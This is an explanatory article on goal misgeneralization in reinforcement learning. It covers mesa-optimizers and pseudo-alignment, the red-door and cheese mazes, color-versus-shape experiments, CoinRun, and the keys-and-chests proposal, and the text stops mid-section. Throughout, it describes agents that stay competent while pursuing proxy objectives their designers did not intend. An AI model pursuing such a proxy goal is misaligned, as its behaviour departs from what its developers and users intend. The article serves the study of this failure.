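# Keys-and-chests gridworlds and maze examples of learned objectives

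## How a trained agent can come to pursue something other than its reward

Keys-and-chests gridworlds and maze examples are small, simple environments that AI safety researchers use to study one kind of training failure, in which an agent learns its task well but competently pursues the wrong goal when its surroundings change slightly. In one example, an agent that should be opening chests keeps collecting keys it has no use for. In others, an agent walks to a red object or a green arrow when it should reach a door or an exit. The examples began as thought experiments in 2019, and researchers have since built several of them, or close variants, and trained agents in them. The terms used to describe them come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, and from a 2019 paper on how training can produce goals that nobody specified.

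### Gridworlds, policies and return

A gridworld is a board of cells, like a chessboard, on which the agent occupies one cell at a time. Leike, Martic and colleagues built a set of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), and their conventions are typical. A board measures at most ten cells by ten. At each step the agent moves left, right, up or down, and if a wall blocks the way it stays where it is. Entering the goal cell earns 50 points and ends the episode (one run of the game). The agent loses one point per step, so reaching the goal in ten steps earns 40 points in total.

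Leike and colleagues chose such simple gridworlds because they make the learning problem easy and leave few confounding factors. They also saw them as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten board is unlikely to behave well in an environment that is much harder to test. Researchers still use the format. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models received the board as rows of text characters and answered with one of the same four moves.

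The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In the experiments that matter here the policy is a neural network, and its behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. The reward is a number that the environment hands back after each action, according to a rule that the designer writes. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards marked down. In slightly simplified notation, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the expected return of a policy π as

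```
V(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + ... ]
```

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, E is an average over random outcomes, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a chest worth one point counts for about 0.90 if the agent opens it after ten steps and about 0.61 after fifty. Shorter routes therefore score higher even when steps carry no penalty. Most of the experiments also vary the layout of walls and objects from episode to episode. Each layout is called a level, and training aims to maximize the average score over many levels.

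Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for parameters with a high expected return. The network begins by acting roughly at random. The learning algorithm runs it through many levels, records which actions came before good and bad returns, and adjusts the parameters to make the better actions more likely. The main experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between gathering experience with the current policy and using that experience to improve the policy, and it limits the incentive to change the policy far in any one round. The network never receives a description of the task, only a long series of small changes that tended to raise the score.

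### What training selects

Most early discussion of these examples took its terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes what a system was designed or trained to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs and chose one that works, but the cap itself does not search for anything. In the paper's sense, an optimizer is a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so its outward behavior alone does not establish that it is one.

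The learning algorithm is an optimizer by this definition. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and call its selection criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is normally the expected return. The trained network may sometimes run a search of its own. It is then a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the objective of its search is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training.

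A system's behavioral objective is the one an observer would infer from what it does. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the output of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which would infer a reward function from behavior without error. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, though the cap's may be uninformative because it may only be to behave as that bottle cap behaves. A network that relies on a set of learned habits and does no internal search has a behavioral objective but no mesa-objective, and researchers disagree about whether such a network has a goal at all.

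Hubinger and colleagues describe in two lines how a mesa-optimizer relates to training. For simplicity, they assume that the mesa-optimizer finds the policy that scores best on its own objective.

```
θ*  = argmax over θ of  E[ O_base(π_θ) ],   where
π_θ = argmax over π of  E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
```

The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, and "argmax" means the choice that maximizes the expression after it. In the second line, a given setting of the parameters fixes a mesa-objective, O_mesa, and the network follows the policy π_θ that does best on that objective. The first line describes training, which selects θ*, the setting whose policy does best on the base objective, O_base.

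The mesa-objective, O_mesa, does not appear in the first line. Training scores the policy, and the mesa-objective affects that score only through the actions it leads to. Two networks with quite different mesa-objectives get the same score if they act alike on the training levels, and the first line gives no reason to prefer either.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds after it is pressed. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A network that maximizes button presses and a network that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The training data contain enough information to tell which objective is intended, since the reward arrives when the lamp lights, ten seconds after the press. But training selects networks by their behavior, which is the same for both.

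Button-pressing is a proxy objective here. Pressing the button also achieves the base objective in training, but it may not elsewhere, for instance in a room where the button's wire is cut. Hubinger and colleagues call it pseudo-alignment when a mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in all other situations. In their maze example, every door the agent sees in training happens to be red.

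The lamp reward had no flaw, which separates this problem from specification gaming, where an agent exploits a reward that the designer got wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues stress that an agent can end up with an undesired goal even when the specification is correct. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend, from inner alignment, the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

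Training levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal may not prevent an agent from learning the proxy if those levels are rare enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort levels by whether pursuing the proxy reduces the agent's return. On a distinguishing level, pursuing the proxy and pursuing the true goal lead to clearly different behavior, so a policy that pursues the proxy can fall well short of the best achievable return. This shortfall is the policy's regret on that level. If returns run from 0 to 1 and one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, a policy that follows the proxy perfectly on every level loses at most 0.001 of average return. Training usually stops near the best policy rather than exactly at it, so it may never correct a loss that small.

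All this makes a mismatch possible but not necessarily likely. Shah and colleagues write that when several settings of the parameters do well in training, which one results depends on chance, such as the network's random starting parameters, and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a given architecture and learning algorithm to favor some solutions over others. Hubinger and colleagues thought these biases would often favor proxies, because many more objectives agree with the base objective on the training data than agree with it everywhere, and some of these will be simpler to represent.

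Pursuing a proxy can take less computation than pursuing the reward itself. "Risks from Learned Optimization" compares this to biological evolution, which selects for the spread of genes but produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that reasoning. This argument is plausible but theoretical, and it does not predict which proxy a particular network will learn in a particular maze.

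### Three results of a test outside training

As long as the agent stays on familiar levels, a good proxy and the intended objective may be impossible to tell apart by watching it. Telling them apart takes a distribution shift, which is a change between the situations that occur in training and those that the agent meets later. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by the part of the environment that changes, with a gridworld case for each:

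- The agent starts from the right side of the board instead of the bottom.
- Obstacles that used to stand still begin to move.
- The points for moving, for hitting an obstacle and for reaching the target change.
- The agent's view of its surroundings slides over by one cell.

The maze and chest examples are closest to the first of these. The moves and the reward work as they did before, but the layout at the start differs in where the exit is, what color things are, or how many keys there are.

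When tested after such a shift, an agent may behave as intended, show a capability failure or show goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues compare all three outcomes for a single agent. In a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles, the agent has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It is rewarded for visiting the right sphere and penalized for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot walks the correct route, and the agent learns to follow it closely.

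When the experimenters flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. In another test, they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered skilfully through the obstacles behind its new partner and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. This was goal misgeneralization, in which an agent still acts competently after conditions change but appears to pursue something other than the intended objective, in this case following its partner. The intended behavior was to follow at first, register the penalty and then explore to find the right order.

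The competent failure did more damage than the other one. An agent that does nothing in this world, or wanders at random, usually ends with a total of 0 or 1, while the agent behind the anti-expert ended well below zero. *2-D Robustness*, a 2019 note from the work on learned optimization, had already treated capabilities and alignment as two dimensions of robustness. It argues that robust capabilities are good only to the extent that robust alignment matches them. For some systems, total confusion in a new situation might be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

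The two failures are hard to separate cleanly. In the discussion under that note, one commenter granted that there seems to be no very principled way to divide a system's behavior into capabilities and preferences. An ingenious enough observer can describe any blunder as the successful pursuit of some odd objective. The commenter still thought the division was natural in many practical cases, and a later reply pointed out that experiments can help, such as training the system a little further to see whether it already had the skill it seemed to lack.

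Shah and colleagues build much the same test into their definition. A model counts as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities the intended goal calls for, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require that the model represent a goal internally. They call their account of capability provisional, which seems right because "quick" has no fixed meaning, but an experimenter can at least check whether a model meets it.

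Researchers first called this third result "objective robustness failure", following the definition of objective robustness in the 2020 post *clarifying inner alignment terminology*. They later adopted "goal misgeneralization", which is harder to confuse with a mistake in the reward. The newer name is still in use, for example in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which applies it to an agent trained on a board where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved that board without learning the general task of avoiding lava and reaching the goal. To test for this, the researchers built more boards with the goal and lava in different places.

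The first examples are the red-door maze and an experiment that sets color against shape, followed by the maze with a green arrow at its exit and a related one with cheese in the corner. The keys-and-chests world was proposed in September 2019; researchers later trained an agent in a version of it, and others rebuilt it to try a different training method. Other work examines the internal workings of networks that solve mazes. For each case, we can ask what it shows about proxies, including what in the training let the proxy pass for the real objective, and what we assume when we say the agent has a goal.

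## The red-door maze and a test of color against shape

### A maze in which every door is red

The red-door example takes up one paragraph of "Risks from Learned Optimization". Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red. The reward depends only on doors, but a second objective, which depends only on redness, would give the same score in every training maze:

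```
O_base = 1 if the agent reached a door, 0 otherwise
O_alt  = 1 if the agent reached something red, 0 otherwise
```

The agent then moves to mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. If it reliably walks to the blue door, it generalized on O_base. If it reliably walks to the red objects instead, it generalized on O_alt and was only pseudo-aligned. It navigates the maze equally well in both cases.

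| What the agent reaches | O_base | O_alt | Found in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Plain wall | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Blue door | 1 | 0 | No |
| Red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 | No |

The two functions agree on both rows that occur in training and disagree on the two that don't. This depends on every door in the training mazes being red and nothing else within the agent's reach being red. If the mazes had also contained a red vase, the agent could have reached something red without earning a reward, and O_alt would no longer have matched the reward.

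If values are limited to 0 or 1, four objectives fit these training mazes, because training fixes the values in the first two rows and leaves the other two open. The agent could be seeking doors, red things, anything that is either red or a door, or only things that are both. An agent with the last objective would have no target in the test mazes and might wander. An observer would probably record this as a capability failure, even though the agent had learned a definite objective.

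Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that the agent "might also fail to generalize at all". A network trained only on mazes with red doors may do nothing sensible in a maze with blue ones, whatever objective it learned. This is also why the test needs the red objects. Without them, a competent red-seeking agent would have no target, and its behavior could easily be mistaken for incompetence.

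### Why the training data do not settle the objective

Hubinger and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability, meaning that a dataset does not contain enough information to identify one concept. A million more mazes with red doors would not help settle the last two rows of the table, but a single maze with a blue door would rule out O_alt, at least for someone reading the data.

The data from the red-door maze don't contain the information needed to distinguish the candidate objectives. In the button-and-lamp example, the ten-second delay provides this information, but we still can't identify the agent's objective because the two candidate agents behave alike.

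The discounted return makes this precise. Suppose that each press produces one flash of light, that a time step lasts one second, and that the episode never ends. Each flash then comes ten steps after its press, so for any policy

```
V_lamp(π) = γ¹⁰ · V_button(π)
```

Because the factor γ¹⁰ is the same for every policy, the policy that is best for one objective is also best for the other.

Training that scores predictions as well as behavior could use the timing. Hubinger and colleagues consider a system in which a model learns to predict the reward and a planning algorithm, written by programmers, acts on the predictions. The model would lose accuracy if it predicted reward at the moment of the press, so training would correct it even though the mistake does not harm the agent's behavior. This would help with the lamp but not with the red doors, because "door" and "red" predict the reward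 equally well in every training maze. More generally, Hubinger and colleagues note that a learned model of the reward is still underdetermined outside the training distribution.

### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

The experiment closest to the red-door maze uses a single colored object instead of doors. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) adapted a maze game from Procgen, a collection of arcade-like games that generate a new level for each episode. The agent receives the screen as an image and learns by PPO. Its network is convolutional, so it applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. They trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels.

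In some of the experimenters' other tests, the proxy was a place, such as the corner where the goal always lay. Here they put the goal at a random spot in each maze, so only the object's appearance could serve as a proxy. The goal in training was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could match the training goal in color or shape but not both. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, a count that omits some episodes).

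Those details come from the 2022 revision of the paper, retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the 2021 accounts, the agent instead trains on a yellow gem and then chooses between a yellow star and a red gem. In both versions, the agent prefers the object that matches in color. The released code seems to use the line and gem, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) ran that code in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and also describe a yellow line.

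In the red-door maze, the reward function determines whether the agent made a mistake, because a blue door is still a door. In the test that was built, neither object is a yellow line, and nothing in training determines whether the line stood for yellow things or for lines. A designer who wanted yellow objects would therefore count going for the gem as a success. Koch and colleagues make the same point about their 2021 objects, where they call choosing the yellow star undesirable if the agent is supposed to collect gems. The label "goal misgeneralization" also depends on the designer's wishes, since DeepMind (2022) applies it when a goal does not generalize "as desired".

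A skeptic could go further and call the test unfair because the agent had no way of knowing what the designer wanted. Koch and colleagues answer a similar complaint about another of their games, where the goal and its proxy were also indistinguishable in training. In their view, this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, and they expect more realistic environments to contain such proxies too. That seems a good reason to care about the problem, but the ambiguity also limits what the 89% can show. The agent had no evidence about its goal to ignore, so the result shows which option this network favored when training left the choice open. Koch and colleagues attribute the outcome to the network's inductive biases.

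### What the agents were responding to

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the line or the gem was often missing from the images the network received. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network, so in a maze of 25 squares by 25, each square is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When the objects remained, they consisted of one to four colored pixels.

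This makes the original result much weaker as evidence about color and shape. In many episodes the agent could not see the red line, and four pixels leave very little shape to recognize. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may also have learned a search routine, such as following the left wall, to find the goal when it was not visible.

They therefore built a simpler version. The maze is always five squares by five and has no dead ends, the objects have pure colors, and the agent can see their shapes. Training an agent takes about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. A trained agent needs about four steps on average to reach an object, while an agent that moves at random needs 96, so they can use the number of steps to check whether an agent is still competent.

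The choices also need a baseline, because an agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. When the second object was invisible, this happened about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treat 80% as a full preference. Their forum summary, also titled *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that an agent trained on the yellow line reached the yellow gem before the red line 81% of the time, so the agent also preferred color when it could see the shapes.

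They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several competent agents had no preference. When the same agents chose between the yellow gem and a green line, many went for the line. When the line was blue, all preferred the gem and some became less competent.

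A preference for color over shape would not explain why the color of the line matters this much, since none of the three lines is yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to how computers store color. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. On a black background, a red line does not show up in the green grid. An agent that relies on that grid will go to the yellow gem because it is the only object the agent can detect.

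To test this, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because both preferences would come from relying on the green grid. The two preferences were correlated, with an R² of 0.56, so one accounts for a little over half of the variation in the other. This supports the more cautious claim in their conclusion, that the color encoding explains part of the behavior.

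Shape may account for some of the rest. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect a green line and a yellow gem equally well, so the grid alone does not explain why it would pick the line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that it had learned something about both shape and color. They also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only one grid contains the goal, and expected no misgeneralization. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

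Changing only the random seed could reverse an agent's choice. The forum summary describes two fully competent agents, numbered after their seeds. Agent 3016 went for the green line, and agent 3472 went for the yellow gem. In a batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so a test of one or two agents would almost certainly have missed it.

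### Shape over color in another network

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. On average, shape influenced their agents' choices more than color did. Their mazes are eight squares by eight, and each square is 16 by 16 pixels in the image the agent receives. They trained one agent for each of 12 goal objects, which combined three colors with four shapes, and then offered the agents pairs of objects, including colors and shapes that were new to them.

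The average hides large differences between objects. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature. Each of these agents came from a single seed, so the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek are a reason for some caution about the comparison between the cross and the diamond. The averages over many agents are more reliable.

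Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the agents' convolutional networks, which earlier research on image recognition had found to favor shape. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents that preferred the yellow gem also had convolutional networks. The two setups differ in the exact network, the colors and how the objects are drawn, so comparing them does not show which difference matters most.

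An agent's earlier training also affects what it learns. Brown and Young trained copies of their 12 agents further on a second goal. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. Its preference for red grew stronger instead. Red already led it to the new goal, so it could succeed without learning as much about the shape. By the same reasoning, an agent that had learned to seek red objects before entering the red-door maze might learn little about doors there.

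## The green-arrow maze and a test with cheese in the corner

### A larger maze with the arrow moved

In the red-door test, the agent sees objects it has never seen before. In September 2019 Evan Hubinger, the first author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", proposed a test that instead moves a familiar object. The agent trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each, and its task is to get to the end. The test maze is larger, and the arrow is no longer at the end.

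Hubinger described three possible outcomes. The agent may get lost because it learned to solve only small mazes. It may have learned to solve mazes in general and go to the end. Or it may find its way through the larger maze just as well but go to the arrow. Hubinger counts only the last as a failure of inner alignment, because he uses the term only when the agent's capabilities generalize but its objective does not.

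That definition explains why the test changes two things at once. The larger maze tests the agent's skill, since an agent could solve small mazes with habits that fail in larger ones. The moved arrow tests the objective, because the arrow and the end of the maze are in the same place throughout training.

| | Arrow at the end | Arrow somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Same as training | Tests the objective |
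| Larger maze | Tests navigation | Tests both, as Hubinger proposed |

If the experimenter changes both and the agent gets lost in the larger maze, the experimenter can't tell which target it would have chosen. Running the other two tests in the table separately would show which change caused the failure.

### What would make the experiment convincing

Hubinger had sketched the general idea a little earlier in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. He proposed training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then seeing which one it pursues where they differ. He also suggested repeating the experiment with models of different capacities or inductive biases to see whether the favored proxy changes.

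The arrow proposal added that the environment should contain many proxies that are impossible, or nearly impossible, to tell apart from the true reward during training. But Hubinger warned against building such a proxy on purpose. If experimenters make two reward functions identical on the training data, they shouldn't be surprised when the agent generalizes according to the wrong one. He thought this was already a good part of the problem, but he wanted to show that the problem also arises when nobody has arranged it.

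This calls for an environment that is fairly natural but simple enough for the experimenters to predict the likely proxies and build a test for each. Hubinger suspected that a physics sandbox would strike the best balance, and also mentioned Minecraft and gridworlds. By these standards, the arrow maze illustrates the problem more than it provides the experiment he wanted, because its arrow and exit coincide by design.

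Hubinger also hypothesized that agents would favor proxies that are easier to optimize for and proxies that are simpler to specify in terms of the agent's input. A green arrow seems simple to specify, since it is a patch of green pixels, while recognizing the end of a maze may require some grasp of the layout. Ideally, the environment would include proxies with and without these properties, so that an experiment could compare them. He expected proxies whose pursuit furthers the goal as a side effect to appear before instrumental ones, and he thought the network would need to do some internal search.

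One reader liked the maze example but could not tell what the agent was supposed to do in the larger maze. The arrow might be the goal and the exit the proxy, or the exit might be the goal and the arrow the proxy. The designer knows which from the reward function, but the agent faces the same ambiguity in the training mazes. Adding a few training mazes with an extra, unrewarded arrow away from the end would remove this ambiguity. Brown and Young put unrewarded distractor objects in some of their mazes, but these objects always look different from the goal.

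Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, had just written a similar proposal and replied with separate predictions for the two changes. He had in mind a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. If only the arrow moved, he thought the agent would probably stay competent and go either to the end or to the arrow. If the maze also grew, he thought the agent would probably fail completely, although this would depend on how the experimenters encoded the maze for the network.

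Shah wanted a more realistic environment, such as Minecraft, because he hoped to convince machine learning researchers. He was also less interested in which proxies networks favor. He argued that there are so many possible objectives that ordinary training will almost inevitably produce a wrong one, and that knowing which one helps little. That is reasonable if the goal is to show that the problem exists, but choosing training levels that prevent it requires knowing which proxies to rule out.

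### Cheese in the upper right corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze based on Hubinger's idea and reported it alongside the yellow line and gem. The agent is a mouse that earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. The researchers trained it on a modified version of the Procgen game in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it on the original, where the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

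This version drops one of Hubinger's two changes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the trained networks, describes mazes of varying size on a 25-by-25 grid, with padding around the smaller ones. The agent therefore trained on both small and large mazes, and only the position of the cheese was new in the test. The result fits Shah's expectation for a test that moves only the marker, but it isn't evidence for or against his prediction about larger mazes. The network here also had no memory, unlike the one he had in mind.

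The cheese maze also makes the visible object the designer's goal and the place the proxy, the reverse of Hubinger's example. An agent that had learned to go to a certain corner would fail the cheese test, but it could pass the arrow test if the exit were always in that corner. The experiment therefore supports Hubinger's general claim that an agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong target, but not the specific guess that an agent would follow the arrow. If anything, it counts slightly against that guess.

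In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) suggest that the agent preferred the top-right corner because going there is simple in terms of its actions. This is close to Hubinger's guess about proxies that are easy to optimize for. His other guess, about simplicity in the input, would arguably favor the cheese, which is a small yellow patch on the screen. adamShimi, commenting on the post, doubted that the explanation works as well for a maze as for a game in which the agent only has to keep moving right. The mouse has to find a route between the walls whichever target it pursues, so moving up and right is not enough.

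Visibility may also have mattered. If the cheese was sometimes as hard to see as the yellow line and gem, its fixed position would have been a more reliable guide than its appearance. No experiment in this work varied the simplicity or visibility of one target while holding everything else constant, so these explanations remain guesses.

Hubinger's warning applies fully to this first test. The cheese is in the corner of every training maze, so the two objectives are identical during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who rebuilt the environment with the cheese in the top left, point out that the shortest path to the corner is then also the shortest path to the cheese.

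### How far the cheese has to spread

Langosco and colleagues partly addressed the warning with a follow-up experiment. They trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in the upper right, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. At size 1 the cheese is always in the corner, but at larger sizes the corner is an imperfect proxy, because an agent that goes there and waits will often miss the cheese. They then tested every agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

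Test performance improved as the region grew. But the agent kept using location as an imperfect proxy until the region was "quite large", which somewhat surprised the researchers. This result is more interesting than the original one because the training levels now contained evidence that the corner was not the goal.

Data from Mini and colleagues help to show how large the region had to be. They examined 15 of these networks, one for each region size from 1 to 15:

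- The networks trained with regions of size 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five squares by five.
- The network trained with a region of size 5 reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 test mazes. In each of these mazes the cheese lay outside the top-right five by five, and the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner.
- For every region size from 3 to 15, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese the farther it lay from the top-right corner, after accounting for the cheese's distance from the point where the paths split.

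So there was no clear size at which location stopped mattering. Its influence was much weaker by size 5, when the agent usually went for the cheese, but some remained at size 15. The size 15 result comes from a statistical model fitted to about 550 mazes per network. Such a model can detect an influence of location even in an agent that seldom misses the cheese, so the result doesn't mean that the network trained at size 15 failed often.

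Because the mazes varied in size, the same region covered more of some mazes than others. A 15-by-15 region covers all of any maze up to 15 squares across, so in those mazes the cheese could be anywhere during training. Even a 5-by-5 region covers the smallest mazes completely. These agents had therefore seen cheese in every part of a small maze, but not far from the corner of a large one.

Too little training does not explain the failures. An earlier forum post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, makes this point about the network trained with a region of size 5. The post shows one maze in which the mouse is three squares from the cheese but heads for the top-right corner.

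More likely, an agent could do well in training by heading for the upper right and turning toward the cheese once it was close. As long as the cheese was always in that part of the maze, heading there took the agent roughly where it needed to go. Detours mattered little because Langosco and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.999, so ten wasted steps lowered the return by only about 1%. In the test, heading for the upper right could lead the agent away from the cheese.

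### Random coins in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues got a much quicker improvement in CoinRun, another Procgen game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points at the right end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in the test, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

In CoinRun, nobody had to build the proxy, because the standard game already puts the coin at the end. This is closer to the natural setting Hubinger wanted. When Shah reviewed the experiments in 2021, he singled out CoinRun as an especially clear case of robust capabilities without a robust objective.

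The researchers then trained new agents with the coin at a random spot in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi read the graph as showing that 2% cut these failures to about a third.

To judge these rates, the researchers estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even the agent that had never trained with a random coin missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, so coins had some effect on its behavior. AdamShimi noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common. He suggested that a few random coins may teach an agent that running right is not enough before it is competent at anything more complicated.

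With a region of size 5, the cheese was away from the exact corner in most training mazes, but location still influenced the agent. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in one training level in fifty removed most of the problem. This is probably because the random coins could be anywhere in a level, just as in the test, while the cheese in a large training maze was never far from the corner. If so, how far the goal is from the proxy in training matters more than how often the two are separated.

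The comparison is not a clean one, because the games differ in more than the placement of the reward. Running right may also be a much simpler habit than finding the way to a corner, although this would lead one to expect CoinRun's proxy to be the harder one to remove. A fairer test would place the cheese the way the researchers placed the coins. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses such a set-up, in a simplified version of the maze from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. It draws the training levels from a mixture:

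```
Λ_α = (1 − α)·Λ_corner + α·Λ_uniform
```

Levels from Λ_corner have the cheese in the top-left corner, while levels from Λ_uniform can have it anywhere. A fraction α of levels come from Λ_uniform. Returns in this maze never exceed 1, so an agent that always takes the shortest path to the corner loses at most α of average return. Raising α increases the pressure on the agent to learn about the cheese without changing how far from the corner the cheese can be. The experiment with growing regions could not increase that pressure without also changing the distance.

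## The keys-and-chests proposal of 2019

Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests game in September 2019, in response to Hubinger's call for experiments, published a few days earlier. The agent can't earn any reward without picking up keys, so it needs the proxy. In the cheese maze and CoinRun, the agent could ignore the proxy without losing anything. A mouse, for example, can reach the cheese without caring about corners. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit Barnett with the idea of moving an agent from a maze where keys are scarce to one where they are not.

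### The rules of the game

The agent moves around a grid with walls, some keys and some chests. Barnett's rules are short:

- When the agent moves onto a key, it picks the key up automatically. It can carry any number of keys.
- Moving onto a chest counts as an attempt to open it. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up both the chest and the key.
- If the agent has no key, nothing happens, and it can walk across the chest's cell as if the cell were empty.
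- The agent earns a reward each time it opens a chest. Keys earn nothing.

The agent therefore decides only where to walk. While carrying a key, it opens any chest it crosses, so even an agent that seeks only keys will open the chests on its route.

Barnett planned to train the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys, hoping it would learn the simple objective of collecting as many keys as possible. It wouldn't need to look for chests, since it would nearly always run into one on the way to the next key. The test mazes would have many keys and few chests, so an agent that had learned this objective would spend its time on keys it couldn't use. Barnett compared this to the human craving for calories, which persisted after calories stopped being scarce. The post only proposed the experiment, but Langosco and colleagues later trained an agent in a version of the game and saw it go out of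 its way to collect surplus keys.

### What one more key is worth

Suppose a level has k keys and c chests, the agent can reach all of them, and it has plenty of time. Each chest takes one key, so the agent can open at most min(k, c) chests. One extra key changes this maximum by

```
min(k + 1, c) − min(k, c) = 1   if k < c
                          = 0   if k ≥ c
```

Each additional key lets the agent open one more chest as long as there are fewer keys than chests. After that, extra keys are useless. The numbers below are illustrative, since Barnett did not specify any.

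| | Training: 5 keys, 10 chests | Test: 10 keys, 5 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Most chests the agent can open | 5 | 5 |
| Gain from one more key | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from one more chest | 0 | 1 |
| Keys left over if the agent collects them all and opens all the chests it can | 0 | 5 |

In the training level, each of the five keys opens one chest, so removing a key would lower the maximum score from five to four. In the test level, the agent can use any five of the ten keys, and the other five don't raise the score. The maximum is the same in both levels, but the number of keys limits it in training and the number of chests limits it in the test.

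Every key in the training levels has a chest it can open, so an agent collects the same keys whether it follows the rule "collect every key" or "collect a key only if there is a chest for it." The two rules differ only when there are surplus keys, which never happens in training, just as blue doors never appear in training in the red-door maze.

A useless key can also attract an agent for reasons unrelated to scarcity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent on a gridworld reliably fetched a key when it needed one to unlock a door, but a useless key also affected its behavior. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned the common association between keys and progress in games. An agent that starts from random parameters has no such association, so it can learn about keys only from the training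 levels.

### How closely key collecting matches the reward

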